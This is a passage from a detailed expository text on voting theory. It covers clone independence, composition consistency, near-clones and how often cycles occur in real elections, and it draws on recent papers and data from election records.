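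A second theorem replaces the requirement of a single winner with a weaker one, that adding a candidate who loses head to head to a current winner never increases the number of winners. Split Cycle violates this in the example above, because d wins alone without c but ties with a when c runs. Holliday and colleagues used a SAT solver to show that, if a rule must also elect one candidate when two are running and their margin is not zero, the weaker requirement is compatible with the other conditions for up to five candidates but not for six.

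Both theorems require the rule to treat candidates alike. Without that condition, a rule could fix an order of the candidates and elect the first one who does not lose to anybody lower in the order. This rule always elects exactly one candidate and satisfies binary expansion consistency, but it favours candidates who come early in the order.

Ties are uncommon under Split Cycle. When the six margins among four candidates are all unequal, they can form 1,920 essentially different patterns. Holliday counts 104 in which Split Cycle elects two candidates and 960 in which the Smith set has more than one member. In simulations with very many voters, Holliday and Pacuit estimate that Split Cycle elects an average of 1.01 candidates when four run, 1.16 when ten run and 1.62 when thirty run. With seven candidates and up to a few thousand voters, it returned more than one winner in only about 1 percent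 more profiles than Schulze's method.

Officials still have to break such a tie. If they use another rule to select one of the tied candidates from the same ballots, and this rule treats all voters equally and all candidates equally, the combined rule violates stability for winners by the theorem of Holliday and colleagues. A lottery formally avoids this, but in the example above c's entry would still reduce d's chance of winning from 100% to 50%. Holliday and Pacuit also suggest a run-off between the tied candidates, in which additional people could vote.

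## Does it matter which of the clones wins?

Clone independence guarantees that some clone wins, but most voters may prefer a different one. Berker and colleagues illustrate this with 12 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a1, a2, b, c |
| 2 | a2, a1, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a2, a1 |
| 3 | c, a2, a1, b |

Candidates a1 and a2 are clones because nobody ranks b or c between them. Instant-runoff voting eliminates a2, who has only two first places, and then c, and a1 beats b by 8 to 4 in the last round. Yet nine of the 12 voters prefer a2 to a1, so a2 would beat a1 by 9 to 3 if b and c withdrew. Seven of those nine rank b or c first, whereas all three voters who prefer a1 to a2 rank a1 first.

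How much it matters which clone wins depends on what the clones have in common. In Zavist and Tideman's spatial model, clones are so close together that it makes little difference to voters which one wins. But two members of one party may agree on policy and differ in competence, which gives voters good reason to care which of them wins.

### Composition consistency

In 1996 the social choice theorists Gilbert Laffond, Jean Lainé and Jean-François Laslier, apparently unaware of Tideman's work, proposed a criterion that covers this choice too. It compares the direct result of a rule with the result of a two-stage procedure:

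1. Sort the candidates into groups, each of which is a clone set or a single candidate.
2. Treat each group as one candidate and apply the rule to the shortened ballots.
3. Apply the rule again within each winning group, using every voter's ranking of its members.

A rule is composition consistent if it treats all candidates alike and, for every profile and every such grouping, elects the same candidates in one stage as in two. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) describes this as choosing "the best variant of the best project" whether or not the projects and their variants compete in separate rounds.

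In the 12-voter election, a1 and a2 form one group, and b and c are each in a group of their own. Treating the pair as a single candidate a shortens the ballots to five abc, four bca and three cab. Instant-runoff voting elects a on these ballots, and then a2 within the pair. But it elects a1 on the original ballots, so it is not composition consistent.

Composition consistency implies clone independence. If the clones are grouped as one candidate, the shortened ballots are the same before and after a clone withdraws, apart from the group's name, so the rule returns the same winners from both. Under a composition-consistent rule, an outsider wins the real election exactly when it wins the shortened one, and some clone wins exactly when the group does. The withdrawal therefore cannot change which outsiders win or whether some clone wins. The converse is false, since instant-runoff voting is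 independent of clones but, as the 12-voter election shows, not composition-consistent.

Composition consistency, the stronger criterion, still allows one clone's withdrawal to change which of the others wins. In the election where v, w and x are clones in a cycle, ranked pairs elects v, but it elects x if w withdraws. The criterion allows this because ranked pairs would elect the same winners, with or without w, if only the clones were running. It only prevents candidates outside a clone set from affecting which clone is chosen.

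### Which rules pass?

The hybrids of the Smith set and instant-runoff voting fail on the same 12 ballots. The clones beat b, b beats c and c beats the clones, so every candidate is in the Smith set, and all four hybrids elect a1. The rules that elect the whole Smith set or Schwartz set also fail, because they elect all four candidates, including a1, which should lose to a2 in the second stage.

Schulze's method and Split Cycle elect a2 here, but they fail on 15 other ballots:

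| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | a1, a2, b, c |
| 5 | c, a2, a1, b |
| 2 | b, c, a1, a2 |
| 2 | b, c, a2, a1 |

Each clone beats b by 7, b beats c by 5, and c beats each clone by 3. In the first stage, both rules elect the pair of clones, because its loss to c is the smallest defeat in the cycle. In the second stage, a1 beats a2 by 8 to 7, so a1 should win alone. But when applied to all four candidates at once, both rules elect both clones. Under Schulze's method, the paths between the clones through b and c have strength 3 in each direction. Both are stronger than a1's direct win by 1, so the clones tie. Split Cycle discards that win because it is the smallest in the cycle a1, a2, b, c.

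This seems to contradict Schulze, who lists composition consistency among the properties of his method. His definition requires the method to give the same result among the clones whether it is applied to them alone or to all candidates. This covers the choice within a clone set, and clone independence covers the choice between the set and outsiders, so together they require much the same as the original criterion.

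The two papers' claims are compatible because they assess different versions of the method. Berker and colleagues tested the simple version. Schulze acknowledges that this version violates his definition, since the strongest path between two clones can run through outsiders. His claim concerns a more elaborate version with a tie-breaking procedure that forbids certain links. On the 15 ballots, if it forbade c's wins over the clones, only a1's direct win over a2 would connect the two, and a1 would win alone.

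River can do worse than tie the clones, because it can elect a2 even though a majority prefers a1. Suppose that one of the five voters with the ranking c, a2, a1, b breaks the ties. River then accepts a2's win over b before it reaches a1's equally strong win over b, and next accepts b's win over c. These two wins block c's win over a2 but not c's win over a1, so a1 has an accepted defeat and a2 wins.

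Ranked pairs avoids these failures when one fixed voter's ballot breaks ties. Its final ranking then keeps clones next to each other, so a majority between two clones can be overruled only by a chain of accepted wins among the clones themselves.

Berker and colleagues prove this by showing that the order of the groups in the final ranking is a possible result of the count on the shortened ballots, and that the order within the winning group is a possible result of the count among its members. With a fixed tie-breaking ballot, each of these counts has only one possible result, so the two-stage procedure elects the same candidate. If only clones cause equal margins and no two candidates tie, the tie-breaking ballot doesn't affect the winner, and plain ranked pairs also passes.

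Nested runoff voting also passes if one voter's ballot breaks its ties. The reversed instant-runoff count that decides each elimination is independent of clones, so the rule eliminates every member of the least popular group before it eliminates anyone else. Once only the winning group is left, the count continues as it would among those clones alone. On the 12 ballots, it eliminates a1, then a2, then c, and elects b.

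The uncovered set passes without favouring any voter. It excludes a candidate if some rival beats that candidate and every candidate who beats the rival beats the excluded candidate too. A candidate outside the clone set has the same result against every clone, so whether one clone excludes another depends only on contests between clones. However, Berker and colleagues note that the uncovered set contains a single candidate only when there is a Condorcet winner. They also warn that another version of the rule, which differs only when pairs tie, is not even independent of clones.

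| Rule | Clone independence | Composition consistency | Treats voters alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | yes | no | yes |
| Tideman's hybrid | yes | no | yes |
| Schulze, simple version | yes | no | yes |
| Split Cycle | yes | no | yes |
| River, one voter's ballot breaks ties | yes | no | no |
| Ranked pairs, one voter's ballot breaks ties | yes | yes | no |
| Ranked pairs, each voter's ballot in turn | yes | no | yes |
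| Nested runoff, one voter's ballot breaks ties | yes | yes | no |
| Uncovered set | yes | yes | yes |

### Two opposite ballots

Ranked pairs violates composition consistency when it uses each voter's ballot in turn as the tie-breaker and elects everyone who wins at least once. Suppose there are two voters, one ranking abc and the other cba. Every pair ties, so the tie-breaking voter's own ranking becomes the result, and the winners are a and c. But a and b are clones. As a group they tie with c, and within the group they tie with each other, so composition consistency requires all three candidates to win.

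The same two ballots yield a more general impossibility. Some rules return one or more rankings of all the candidates instead of winners. Composition consistency requires such a rule to rank the groups, rank the members of each group, and then replace each group with its ranked members. Berker and colleagues prove that no such rule can be composition consistent and treat all voters alike.

The proof uses the fact that b is a clone of a and also a clone of c. When two candidates or groups tie by one vote to one, a rule that treats voters alike and candidates alike must return both orders. Each way of grouping then determines the whole result:

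| Group | Rankings the rule must return |
|---|---|
| a with b | abc, bac, cab, cba |
| b with c | abc, acb, bca, cba |

The two lists differ, so no rule can satisfy both requirements. Rules that only choose winners avoid this conflict, because both groupings lead to a three-way tie.

The theorem depends on an exact tie between opposite ballots, and Berker and colleagues point out that the conflict can be avoided if the number of voters is odd. When ties can occur, one could weaken the criterion to require only that the direct and two-stage results share a ranking. Kemeny's rule meets such a condition for certain kinds of ballots, even though it is not independent of clones.

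The same problem arises with rules that assign each candidate a chance of winning. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) extends the criterion to these rules. Suppose a and b each have a chance of one half, and two clones then replace b. If the clones would have chances of two thirds and one third in an election between only the two of them, a should keep one half and the clones should get one third and one sixth.

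With the ballots abc and cba, drawing a random voter to break the ties in ranked pairs gives a and c one half each and b nothing. If the rule treats voters alike and candidates alike, grouping a with b would give b a quarter and c a half, whereas grouping b with c would give c only a quarter. No single lottery therefore fits both groupings.

### Making other rules composition consistent

Most of the rules that fail would pass if they merged clones first. But clone sets can overlap, so the result may depend on which set one merges. If one voter ranks the candidates abcd and another ranks them dcab, then {c, d} and {a, b, c} are both clone sets, and both contain c.

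Berker and colleagues solve this problem by arranging the clone sets in a tree, which they use to make any rule that treats candidates alike composition consistent. Each branch of the tree is a clone set or a single candidate, and every branching point is one of two kinds:

- At an ordered point, every ballot lists the branches in one fixed order or in exactly the reverse order.
- At an unordered point, no two or more branches form a clone set unless they are all included.

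In the four-candidate example, the top of the tree is an ordered point with three branches: the pair a and b, then c, then d. The pair splits further down.

The modified rule starts at the top of the tree. At an unordered point, it applies the original rule to the branches, treating each as one candidate, and moves to the winning branch. At an ordered point, it compares only the first two branches, because any earlier branch has the same result against any later one. If the first wins, the rule moves to that branch, and if the second wins, it moves to the last branch. If they tie, it follows every branch. It repeats this until it reaches single candidates.

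With this modification, instant-runoff voting elects a2 on the 12 ballots, and Schulze's method elects only a1 on the 15 ballots. The modification has no effect on a rule that is already composition consistent, or on any rule when the ballots contain no clones.

If the original rule treats voters alike, always elects a single candidate, or satisfies the Condorcet or Smith criterion, so does the modified rule. The Condorcet criterion carries over because the branch that contains a Condorcet winner beats every other branch, so a rule that satisfies the criterion chooses that branch at each point until it reaches the winner.

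Laffond and colleagues proposed an earlier remedy that achieves composition consistency by adding winners. It can therefore turn a single winner into a tie, and it does not always preserve the Condorcet criterion.

### What the tree can cost

The modification can destroy monotonicity and participation. Plurality satisfies both, but Berker and colleagues show how it loses them on these 11 ballots:

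| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | a1, a2, a3, b |
| 4 | a3, a1, a2, b |
| 2 | a2, a3, a1, b |
| 3 | b, a1, a2, a3 |

The three clones together beat b by 8 to 3. Among themselves, a1 has five first places, a3 has four and a2 has two, so the modified rule elects a1. Now suppose that one of the three voters who rank b first moves a1 to the top. That voter then ranks b between a1 and the other clones, so no clone set remains. The rule becomes ordinary plurality, and a1 loses to a3 by three votes to four, even though the only change was that one voter ranked a1 higher.

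Participation fails on the same ballots. If the 11 ballots stay the same and a twelfth voter ranks the candidates a1, b, a2, a3, the clone set also disappears. Candidate a3 then wins with four votes, and the new voter gets their last choice because they voted.

A candidate who loses to everybody can also change the result. Suppose a fifth candidate, z, joins the 15-voter election. Two of the voters who prefer a1 to a2 rank z between a1 and a2, and everyone else ranks z last. Every other candidate beats z by a wide margin, but a1 and a2 are no longer clones. The modified version of Schulze's method elects only a1 without z, but elects both a1 and a2 when z runs. Under the original method, adding z doesn't change the result.

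Sudden changes like these led Tideman to call two-stage rules incoherent, because a single ballot can cause them in an electorate of any size.

Berker and colleagues respond with weaker versions of monotonicity, participation and independence from candidates outside the Smith set. These cover only changes that leave the clone sets intact, and the modification preserves all three. They argue that clone sets reflect the candidates' real positions, so realistic changes in the ballots would not alter them. This argument is hard to accept for a large electorate, where one eccentric or careless ballot can break up a clone set even when the candidates' positions stay the same.

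This objection applies less to ranked pairs, which achieves composition consistency without first identifying clones. One ballot that separates two clones changes each margin by at most 2, which affects the result only if two margins are nearly equal or a margin is close to zero.

Berker and colleagues concede that clone sets are unlikely in political elections, so their modification would rarely have any effect there. They expect it to be more useful where copies are easy to make, as when people vote on drafts of a text, a search engine combines the rankings of several others, or evaluators rank AI models, some of which are slightly altered versions of others.

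### Deciding whether to run

The analysis so far assumes a fixed set of candidates, but candidates choose whether to run. In 1934 Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary for governor of Oregon to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes to Zimmerman's 95,519 and Dunne's 86,923. If most of Zimmerman's voters preferred Dunne to Martin, Zimmerman's candidacy may well have kept the Republicans from winning.

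In 2001, the economists Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton studied candidates' decisions to run or withdraw. They call a rule candidate stable if, when everybody is running, no candidate would prefer the result if they withdrew. A rule is unanimous if a candidate whom every voter ranks first always wins. If candidates may have any preferences about one another, as long as each likes their own victory best, the only rule that meets both conditions is a dictatorship, in which one voter's first choice always wins.

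The difficulty for majority rules appears when three voters form a cycle with the rankings abc, bca and cab. If a wins after a tie-break and candidate b prefers c to a, b would withdraw so that c beats a.

Berker and colleagues get around the theorem by assuming that each candidate wants the winner to be as close to them as possible. The distance between two candidates is one less than the size of the smallest clone set containing both, where the set of all candidates counts as a clone set. In the 12-voter election, a1 is at distance 1 from a2 and 3 from both b and c. In the three-voter cycle, b is at distance 2 from both a and c, so b no longer has a reason to withdraw.

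Under this assumption, running is a dominant strategy for every candidate if the rule is independent of clones and always elects a single winner. That is, no candidate gets a worse result by running, whatever the others do. Suppose that a joins and the winner changes from c to some b other than a. Take the smallest clone set that contains both a and c. It contained the winner before a joined, so by clone independence it also contains the new winner, b. Therefore b is at least as close to a as c was.

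Clone independence gives candidates a reason to run only because the model leaves out some preferences they may have. In the simplified Burlington election, the only clones are d and p, so in the model r is equally far from both and has no reason to withdraw. But all 37 of r's voters rank d second and p last. If r shares their view, r would rather withdraw, because instant-runoff voting elects p when r runs and d when r does not.

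### When running is obviously safe

A candidate may also withdraw because the guarantee is hard to believe. The economist Shengwu Li showed in 2017 that this problem arises in auctions. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, bidders always do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, but to see why, they have to think about what others might bid. In an auction with a rising price, they need only stay in until the price reaches that amount.

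Li calls an action obviously dominant if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any alternative, judged from the moment of choice. In the 12-voter election, running is not obviously dominant for a1 under instant-runoff voting. If a1 runs and b withdraws, c wins, at distance 3. If a1 withdraws and everyone else runs, a2 wins, at distance 1. This does not show that a1 should withdraw, because b withdraws in the first case and runs in the second. But a candidate who does not reason through each case may still be afraid to run.

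With the tree, the organizers can wait to ask each candidate about running until the count reaches the branching point directly above that candidate. By then the candidate's smallest clone set has already won. The worst that can happen if a1 runs is that a2 wins, which is also the best that can happen if a1 withdraws, so running is obviously dominant. Berker and colleagues prove this for every rule they modify with the tree, and therefore for every composition-consistent rule. The organizers only have to promise that a member of the candidate's smallest clone set will win, which the candidate can check afterwards.

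However, the procedure is unusual because voters must rank every potential candidate before the candidates decide whether to run. It also assumes that at least one member of each clone set will run.

*Obvious Independence of Clones* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2022) uses "obvious" in a different sense. A voting method passes its test if an observer who follows every step of the count, but can do very little calculation, could see that clones make no difference. Instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs pass. Schulze's method fails because its count cannot be recast as a series of rounds of the kind the test requires.

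According to Berker and colleagues, composition consistency would also let parties appear on the ballot in place of their candidates, with the winning party holding its primary afterwards. The result would be the same, but only if the party's candidates are exact clones and all voters take part in the primary. Many real primaries admit only a party's own supporters. In the 12-voter election, the five voters who rank a1 or a2 first prefer a1 by 3 to 2, so a primary among them would elect a1, as instant-runoff voting does. Anyone who thinks a party's supporters should choose its candidate will not see a1's victory as a defect.

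## Does the guarantee hold for candidates who are only nearly clones?

If even one voter ranks another candidate between a set of clones, they no longer count as clones, and clone independence guarantees nothing about them. Its practical value depends on whether the rules that satisfy it still resist vote splitting when a few ballots separate the clones.

### Two measures of closeness

Delemazure measures how close a pair of candidates is to being clones in two ways:

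- The deletion measure, α, is the smallest share of voters one would have to remove so that all the others rank the pair next to each other.
- The swap measure, β, is the average number of candidates that a voter ranks between the two. This is also the number of swaps between neighbours needed to bring them together.

Exact clones score zero on both measures. With three candidates, the measures are equal because at most one candidate can come between the other two. With more candidates, they can differ greatly. Suppose ten voters rank 100 candidates. Five voters begin with a2, a1, a3, and four begin with a1, a2, a3. The last voter begins with a1, a3 and ranks a2 last. Only one voter in ten separates a1 from a2, so α is 0.1, but that voter ranks 98 candidates between them, so β is 9.8. For a1 and a3, both measures are 0.4.

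With *m* candidates, the average of α over all pairs is always (*m* − 2)/*m*, because each ballot has exactly *m* − 1 neighbouring pairs. Every election with four candidates therefore has a pair that at least half the voters rank next to each other. The average of β over all pairs is always (*m* − 2)/3.

Near-clones also have similar margins over other candidates. A ballot that ranks z between x and y adds 1 to one candidate's margin over z and subtracts 1 from the other's, a difference of 2. If a share α of *n* voters separate x and y, their margins over any outsider differ by at most 2α*n*.

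### Why no rule tolerates any departure from exact clones

The obvious extension of clone independence applies its two conditions to every pair whose α is below some small threshold. Delemazure proves that no rule that follows the majority when two candidates are running can satisfy this, however low the threshold. The proof uses one profile:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| k | a, b, c |
| k | c, b, a |
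| 1 | a, c, b |

Candidates b and c are exact clones. Only the last voter separates a from b, so their α is 1/(2k + 1), which falls below any threshold if k is large enough. Candidate a beats both b and c by one vote, and c beats b by one vote. Whoever wins, the extended criterion fails:

- If a wins and then withdraws, its near-clone b should win, but c beats b.
- If b wins and then withdraws, its clone c should win, but a beats c.
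- If c wins and then withdraws, its clone b should win, but a beats b.

Since there are only three candidates, the same proof works for β.

A Condorcet rule elects a here, so only the first case matters for ranked pairs and similar rules. It is debatable whether their behaviour is a defect. Candidate b is almost a clone of a and exactly a clone of c, so the criterion requires b to inherit a's victory over c, even though c is closer to b than a is. Delemazure concedes that this may be too demanding, since the voters who separate two near-clones may rank one first and the other last.

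### A weaker requirement

The weaker version requires only that at least one of the two near-clones can withdraw without changing whether one of the pair wins or whether any given outsider wins. In the profile above, b can withdraw. This version rules out elections in which each near-clone would win if the other withdrew, but neither wins when both run.

The weaker condition still allows one near-clone to spoil the election for the other. In the simplified Burlington election, the Republican r spoils the election for the Democrat d under instant-runoff voting, although 71 of the 100 voters rank the two next to each other. The condition still holds because the winner, p, also wins if d withdraws.

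Even so, instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs and Schulze's method all violate it when there are four or more candidates, for every α above zero. These 405 ballots show the problem for instant-runoff voting:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 100 | a, b, c, d |
| 100 | b, a, c, d |
| 100 | d, a, b, c |
| 101 | c, d, a, b |
| 2 | a, d, b, c |
| 2 | b, d, a, c |

Only the last four voters, 1 percent of the total, separate a from b. Candidate d has the fewest first places, 100, so the count eliminates d, then c, then b, and a wins. If b withdraws, the last two voters' ballots go to d instead of a. This puts d one vote ahead of c, so the count eliminates c first, and d beats a by 203 to 202. If a withdraws instead, d beats b by the same score. A near-clone wins only if both run. Replacing 100 with a larger number can make the share of separating ballots arbitrarily small.

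The example for ranked pairs and Schulze's method, scaled to 2,000 voters, is:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 994 | d, a, b, c |
| 987 | c, a, b, d |
| 10 | b, c, a, d |
| 2 | a, b, d, c |
| 3 | c, a, d, b |
| 4 | d, c, a, b |

Thirteen voters, 0.65 percent of the total, rank another candidate between a and b. Ten of them rank c there, which is enough for c to beat a by 8 votes and lose to b by 12. Candidate a beats b by 1,980 and d by 4, and d beats b by 2. Ranked pairs accepts the wins of a over b and b over c, skips c's win over a, and elects a. If b is removed, no chain of pairwise wins leads from a to c, so c wins. If a is removed instead, d beats b, b beats c, and d wins. Schulze's method elects the same candidate in each case.

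These examples need very close contests, because an outsider can beat one near-clone and lose to the other only if both margins are smaller than 2α*n*, which is 26 votes here. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not imply that near-clones often change results. Delemazure leaves open whether any sensible rule could do better with four or more candidates.

### Three candidates and small Smith sets

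With three candidates and a single winner, all three rules satisfy the weaker condition. For instant-runoff voting this holds as long as α is at most one third. Let a and b be the near-clones and c the third candidate. If the count eliminates a or b first, that candidate can withdraw without any effect. If it eliminates c first, at most a third of the voters rank c first. At most another third rank c between a and b, and one of the near-clones, say a, is above c on at least half of those ballots. If b withdraws, at most a third plus a sixth of the voters prefer c to a, so a still beats c. (An exact tie is possible only if the original election had several winners.)

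The limit of one third is exact. Suppose 21 voters rank the candidates cab, 12 acb, 12 bca, 10 abc and 10 bac, so that 37 percent rank c between a and b. The count eliminates c, which has 21 first places to 22 each for a and b, and a then wins. But if either a or b withdraws, c beats the other by 33 to 32. With more voters, the share in such examples can be as close to one third as one likes.

Ranked pairs and Schulze's method satisfy the weaker condition for every α. If there is a Condorcet winner, a losing near-clone can withdraw. Otherwise, suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. If c wins, b can withdraw, because c beats a. If a or b wins, a can withdraw, because b beats c.

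This argument extends to larger elections in which the Smith set has at most three members. It requires an odd number of voters, so that no pair ties, and a rule that elects a single member of the Smith set and ignores candidates outside it. Removing a near-clone outside the Smith set therefore doesn't change the result. If both near-clones are inside, the three members form a cycle, and removing the right near-clone makes one of the other two the Condorcet winner. Delemazure also applies the theorem to Copeland's rule, but that rule elects all three members of such a cycle, so removing any of them changes the result.

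The theorem covers most real elections, since those without a Condorcet winner generally have a Smith set of three. But its proof does not depend on the two candidates being close, and the theorem also covers Kemeny's rule, which is not even independent of exact clones. Meeting the weaker condition is therefore little evidence that a rule handles clones well.

### How often clones and near-clones occur

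Delemazure looked for clones in three collections of rankings:

| Data | Elections | Voters in each | Candidates in each | Elections with exact clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 43 to 2,905 | 3 to 14 | 0% |
| Figure-skating competitions | 48 | 7 to 9 | 14 to 30 | 46% |
| Group deliberations | 2,581 | 5 | 4 | 36.5% |

The Scottish elections, held between 2007 and 2022, filled several council seats at once, so parties often nominated more than one candidate. This makes them a good place to look for clones in politics, but none contains an exact pair of clones, even though Delemazure kept only the ballots that ranked every candidate, which made the electorates much smaller.

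Near-clones are common, however. The closest pair of candidates in a Scottish election has an average α of 0.24, meaning that about three quarters of the voters rank the two together. In almost all the closest pairs, the two candidates are from the same party, including 99.4 percent of the pairs with α of at most 0.2. Among pairs from different parties, the closest has an average α of 0.45. But candidates from the same party aren't necessarily clones. In one Scottish election that *Proportionality in Practice* (2025) examines, 1,624 voters ranked both Labour candidates above everybody else, far fewer than the number who ranked a Labour candidate first.

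The other two collections have few voters, which makes exact clones more likely, but exact clones occur in them more often than chance would predict. In the deliberations, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written to summarize the group's opinions. Five random rankings of four candidates contain exact clones only 17.3 percent of the time, less than half the observed rate. Skating judges rank by skill, so their rankings resemble one another. If every judge ranks the same skater between two others, α for those two is 1 but β is only 1, so the swap measure is more informative there.

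### How the rules perform on real ballots

Delemazure then removed candidates and recounted. The following table shows how often the original, stronger condition holds for near-clones whose α is above zero and at most 0.2:

| Data | Instant-runoff | Ranked pairs | Borda | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish elections | 94% | 94% | 84% | 84% |
| Figure skating | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
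| Deliberations | 85% | 83% | 71% | 73% |

These figures are the share of cases in which a rule satisfies the condition, although the caption in Delemazure's paper calls them the share in which it breaks the condition. Instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs score 100 percent for exact clones, where they provably satisfy the condition. Delemazure also writes that all four rules satisfy the weaker version for more than 90 percent of pairs, which matches the figures only if they measure how often a rule satisfies the condition.

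The two clone-independent rules have a clear advantage for near-clones in the Scottish elections and the deliberations. The skating data do not distinguish between the rules, because most competitions have a clear winner. Protection is also stronger when candidates are closer to being clones. In the Scottish elections, ranked pairs satisfies the condition 94 percent of the time for near-clones, compared with 78 percent for all pairs.

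Most of the remaining Scottish failures probably occur when the winner withdraws and the near-clone does not win instead, as in the three-candidate proof. In 98 percent of these Scottish elections, no losing candidate could change the ranked pairs result by withdrawing. The figure is 93 percent for instant-runoff voting, 84 percent for Borda and 68 percent for plurality. This test covers all spoilers, including those that immunity to spoilers is meant to exclude.

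The weaker condition is again uninformative. In the deliberations, instant-runoff voting violates it for 5 percent of the pairs with an α of 0.4 but only 3 percent of the pairs that nobody ranks together. A pair that nobody ranks together usually includes an unpopular statement, and removing it does not affect the result.

### Finding larger groups of near-clones

Checking a pair of candidates is easy, but parties and factions may have more than two. Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections*, compare three definitions for groups of any size:

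- Independent clones are a group that at least a given number of voters rank together. For pairs this is equivalent to the deletion measure.
- Approximate clones are a group whose members every voter ranks close together, with at most a given number of outsiders in between.
- Subelection clones come from dividing all the candidates into groups such that the same voters rank every group together.

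A computer can easily find independent clones by taking each group of adjacent candidates on each ballot and counting on how many other ballots those candidates also appear together. Finding approximate clones is much harder. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that deciding whether a group of a given size exists is NP-complete. Their proof turns a network into an election, where each point becomes a candidate and, for each link, one voter ranks the two linked candidates too far apart to belong to the same group. A group of approximate clones is then a set of points with no links between them, and finding such a set of a given size is a known hard problem. The search is still fast if only a few outsiders may come between the clones.

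Dividing all the candidates into a limited number of small groups is computationally easy for exact clones but NP-complete for all three kinds of imperfect clones, which is an obstacle to merging near-clones before the count. A rule that merged them would also need a cutoff for closeness, and a single ballot could move a group across it. Tideman objected to this kind of sudden change in two-stage rules.

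### Is full clone independence worth a more complicated rule?

If large elections contain near-clones but no exact clones, a simpler rule that handles exact clones imperfectly may be good enough. Tideman considered minimax the only serious rival to ranked pairs, and thought it might suit most electorates because clones make it fail only in unusual cases. For it to fail, at least three clones must form a cycle, and either that cycle must lie inside a larger one or the clones must beat some outsider by less than the smallest margin in their own cycle.

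A faction also has no reason to nominate clones under minimax, because clones cannot make an outsider's worst defeat any larger. Tideman notes, however, that nominating clones can be a useful strategy under Kemeny's, Copeland's and Black's rules, although these rules always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one, so the strategy matters less than it does under Borda.

Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, prefers minimax to every other rule for electing a chief executive. He argues that ordinary citizens would struggle to understand Schulze's method, and reports that minimax was best at choosing a good winner in several kinds of simulation. According to Darlington, Tideman in 2019 ranked minimax a close second to a rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses instant-runoff voting. Neither rule is independent of clones.

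Recent data support Tideman's view that the dangerous cases are rare in public elections. With exact clones, a Condorcet rule can violate clone independence only if there is no Condorcet winner before a clone withdraws or none afterwards. If there is one both times, the winner changes only when the clone who withdraws was the Condorcet winner. The remaining clones beat the same outsiders, so the new Condorcet winner must be one of them. The frequency of elections without a Condorcet winner therefore limits how much harm clones can do.

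| Source | Elections | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Graham-Squire and McCune | 182 American ranked-choice elections, 2004–2022 | 1 |
| Todd and Volić | 538 American ranked-choice elections | 2 |
| Todd and Volić | 1,070 Scottish council elections | 14 |
| Todd and Volić | 328 Australian elections | 0 |

Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, included only elections in which no candidate had a majority of first-place votes, where cycles are most likely. They found one cycle, in the 2021 council election in Ward 2 of Minneapolis. Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Voters could rank only three of the five candidates, so the cycle might have disappeared with complete ballots. The other American case is a 2022 school board election in Oakland, which *Ranked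 Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes as the first documented election without a Condorcet winner in which voters could rank every candidate.

Todd and Volić report that, ties aside, minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's method agree on the winner in all 16 elections without a Condorcet winner. They name Worlobah as the common winner in Minneapolis, but the margins they give imply that the winner was Arab, whose only defeat was by 15 votes.

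Cycles are also rare in survey data. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) turned voters' ratings of parties and candidates into rankings for 253 national elections in 59 countries. They found only one cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters.

However, this evidence comes from elections in which parties had already limited the number of similar candidates, and most of the surveys asked about whole parties. Tideman pointed out that when parties prevent vote splitting in this way, they also deny the full electorate a choice among similar candidates. If a rule encouraged parties to nominate several candidates each, cycles among near-clones could become more common. The Scottish elections are the best available test because parties there nominate several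 candidates. Cycles were still rare, and in at least one of the 14 exceptions, the 2022 election in Aberdeenshire's West Garioch ward, no two candidates belonged to the same party.

Strategic voting could also create more cycles. Minimax and ranked pairs can reward voters for burying a rival, but the American and Scottish elections used instant-runoff voting or its multi-winner relative, which do not. A rare failure can still have serious consequences. Graham-Squire and McCune found only two elections in which instant-runoff voting failed to elect a Condorcet winner, but one of them was Burlington's, after which the city abandoned the rule.

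The case for minimax is weaker in small groups. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found a Condorcet winner in 86 percent of a mixed set of elections, but in only 37 percent of those that ranked cities. Todd and Volić examined 22,309 polls from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website for ranked voting, and 26 percent had no Condorcet winner. The polls are small (those with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 voters), so some of the others may lack one because of head-to-head ties rather than cycles. In 2017 the site's creator, Andrew Myers, changed its default rule from Schulze's method to minimax, citing Darlington's paper as the main reason.
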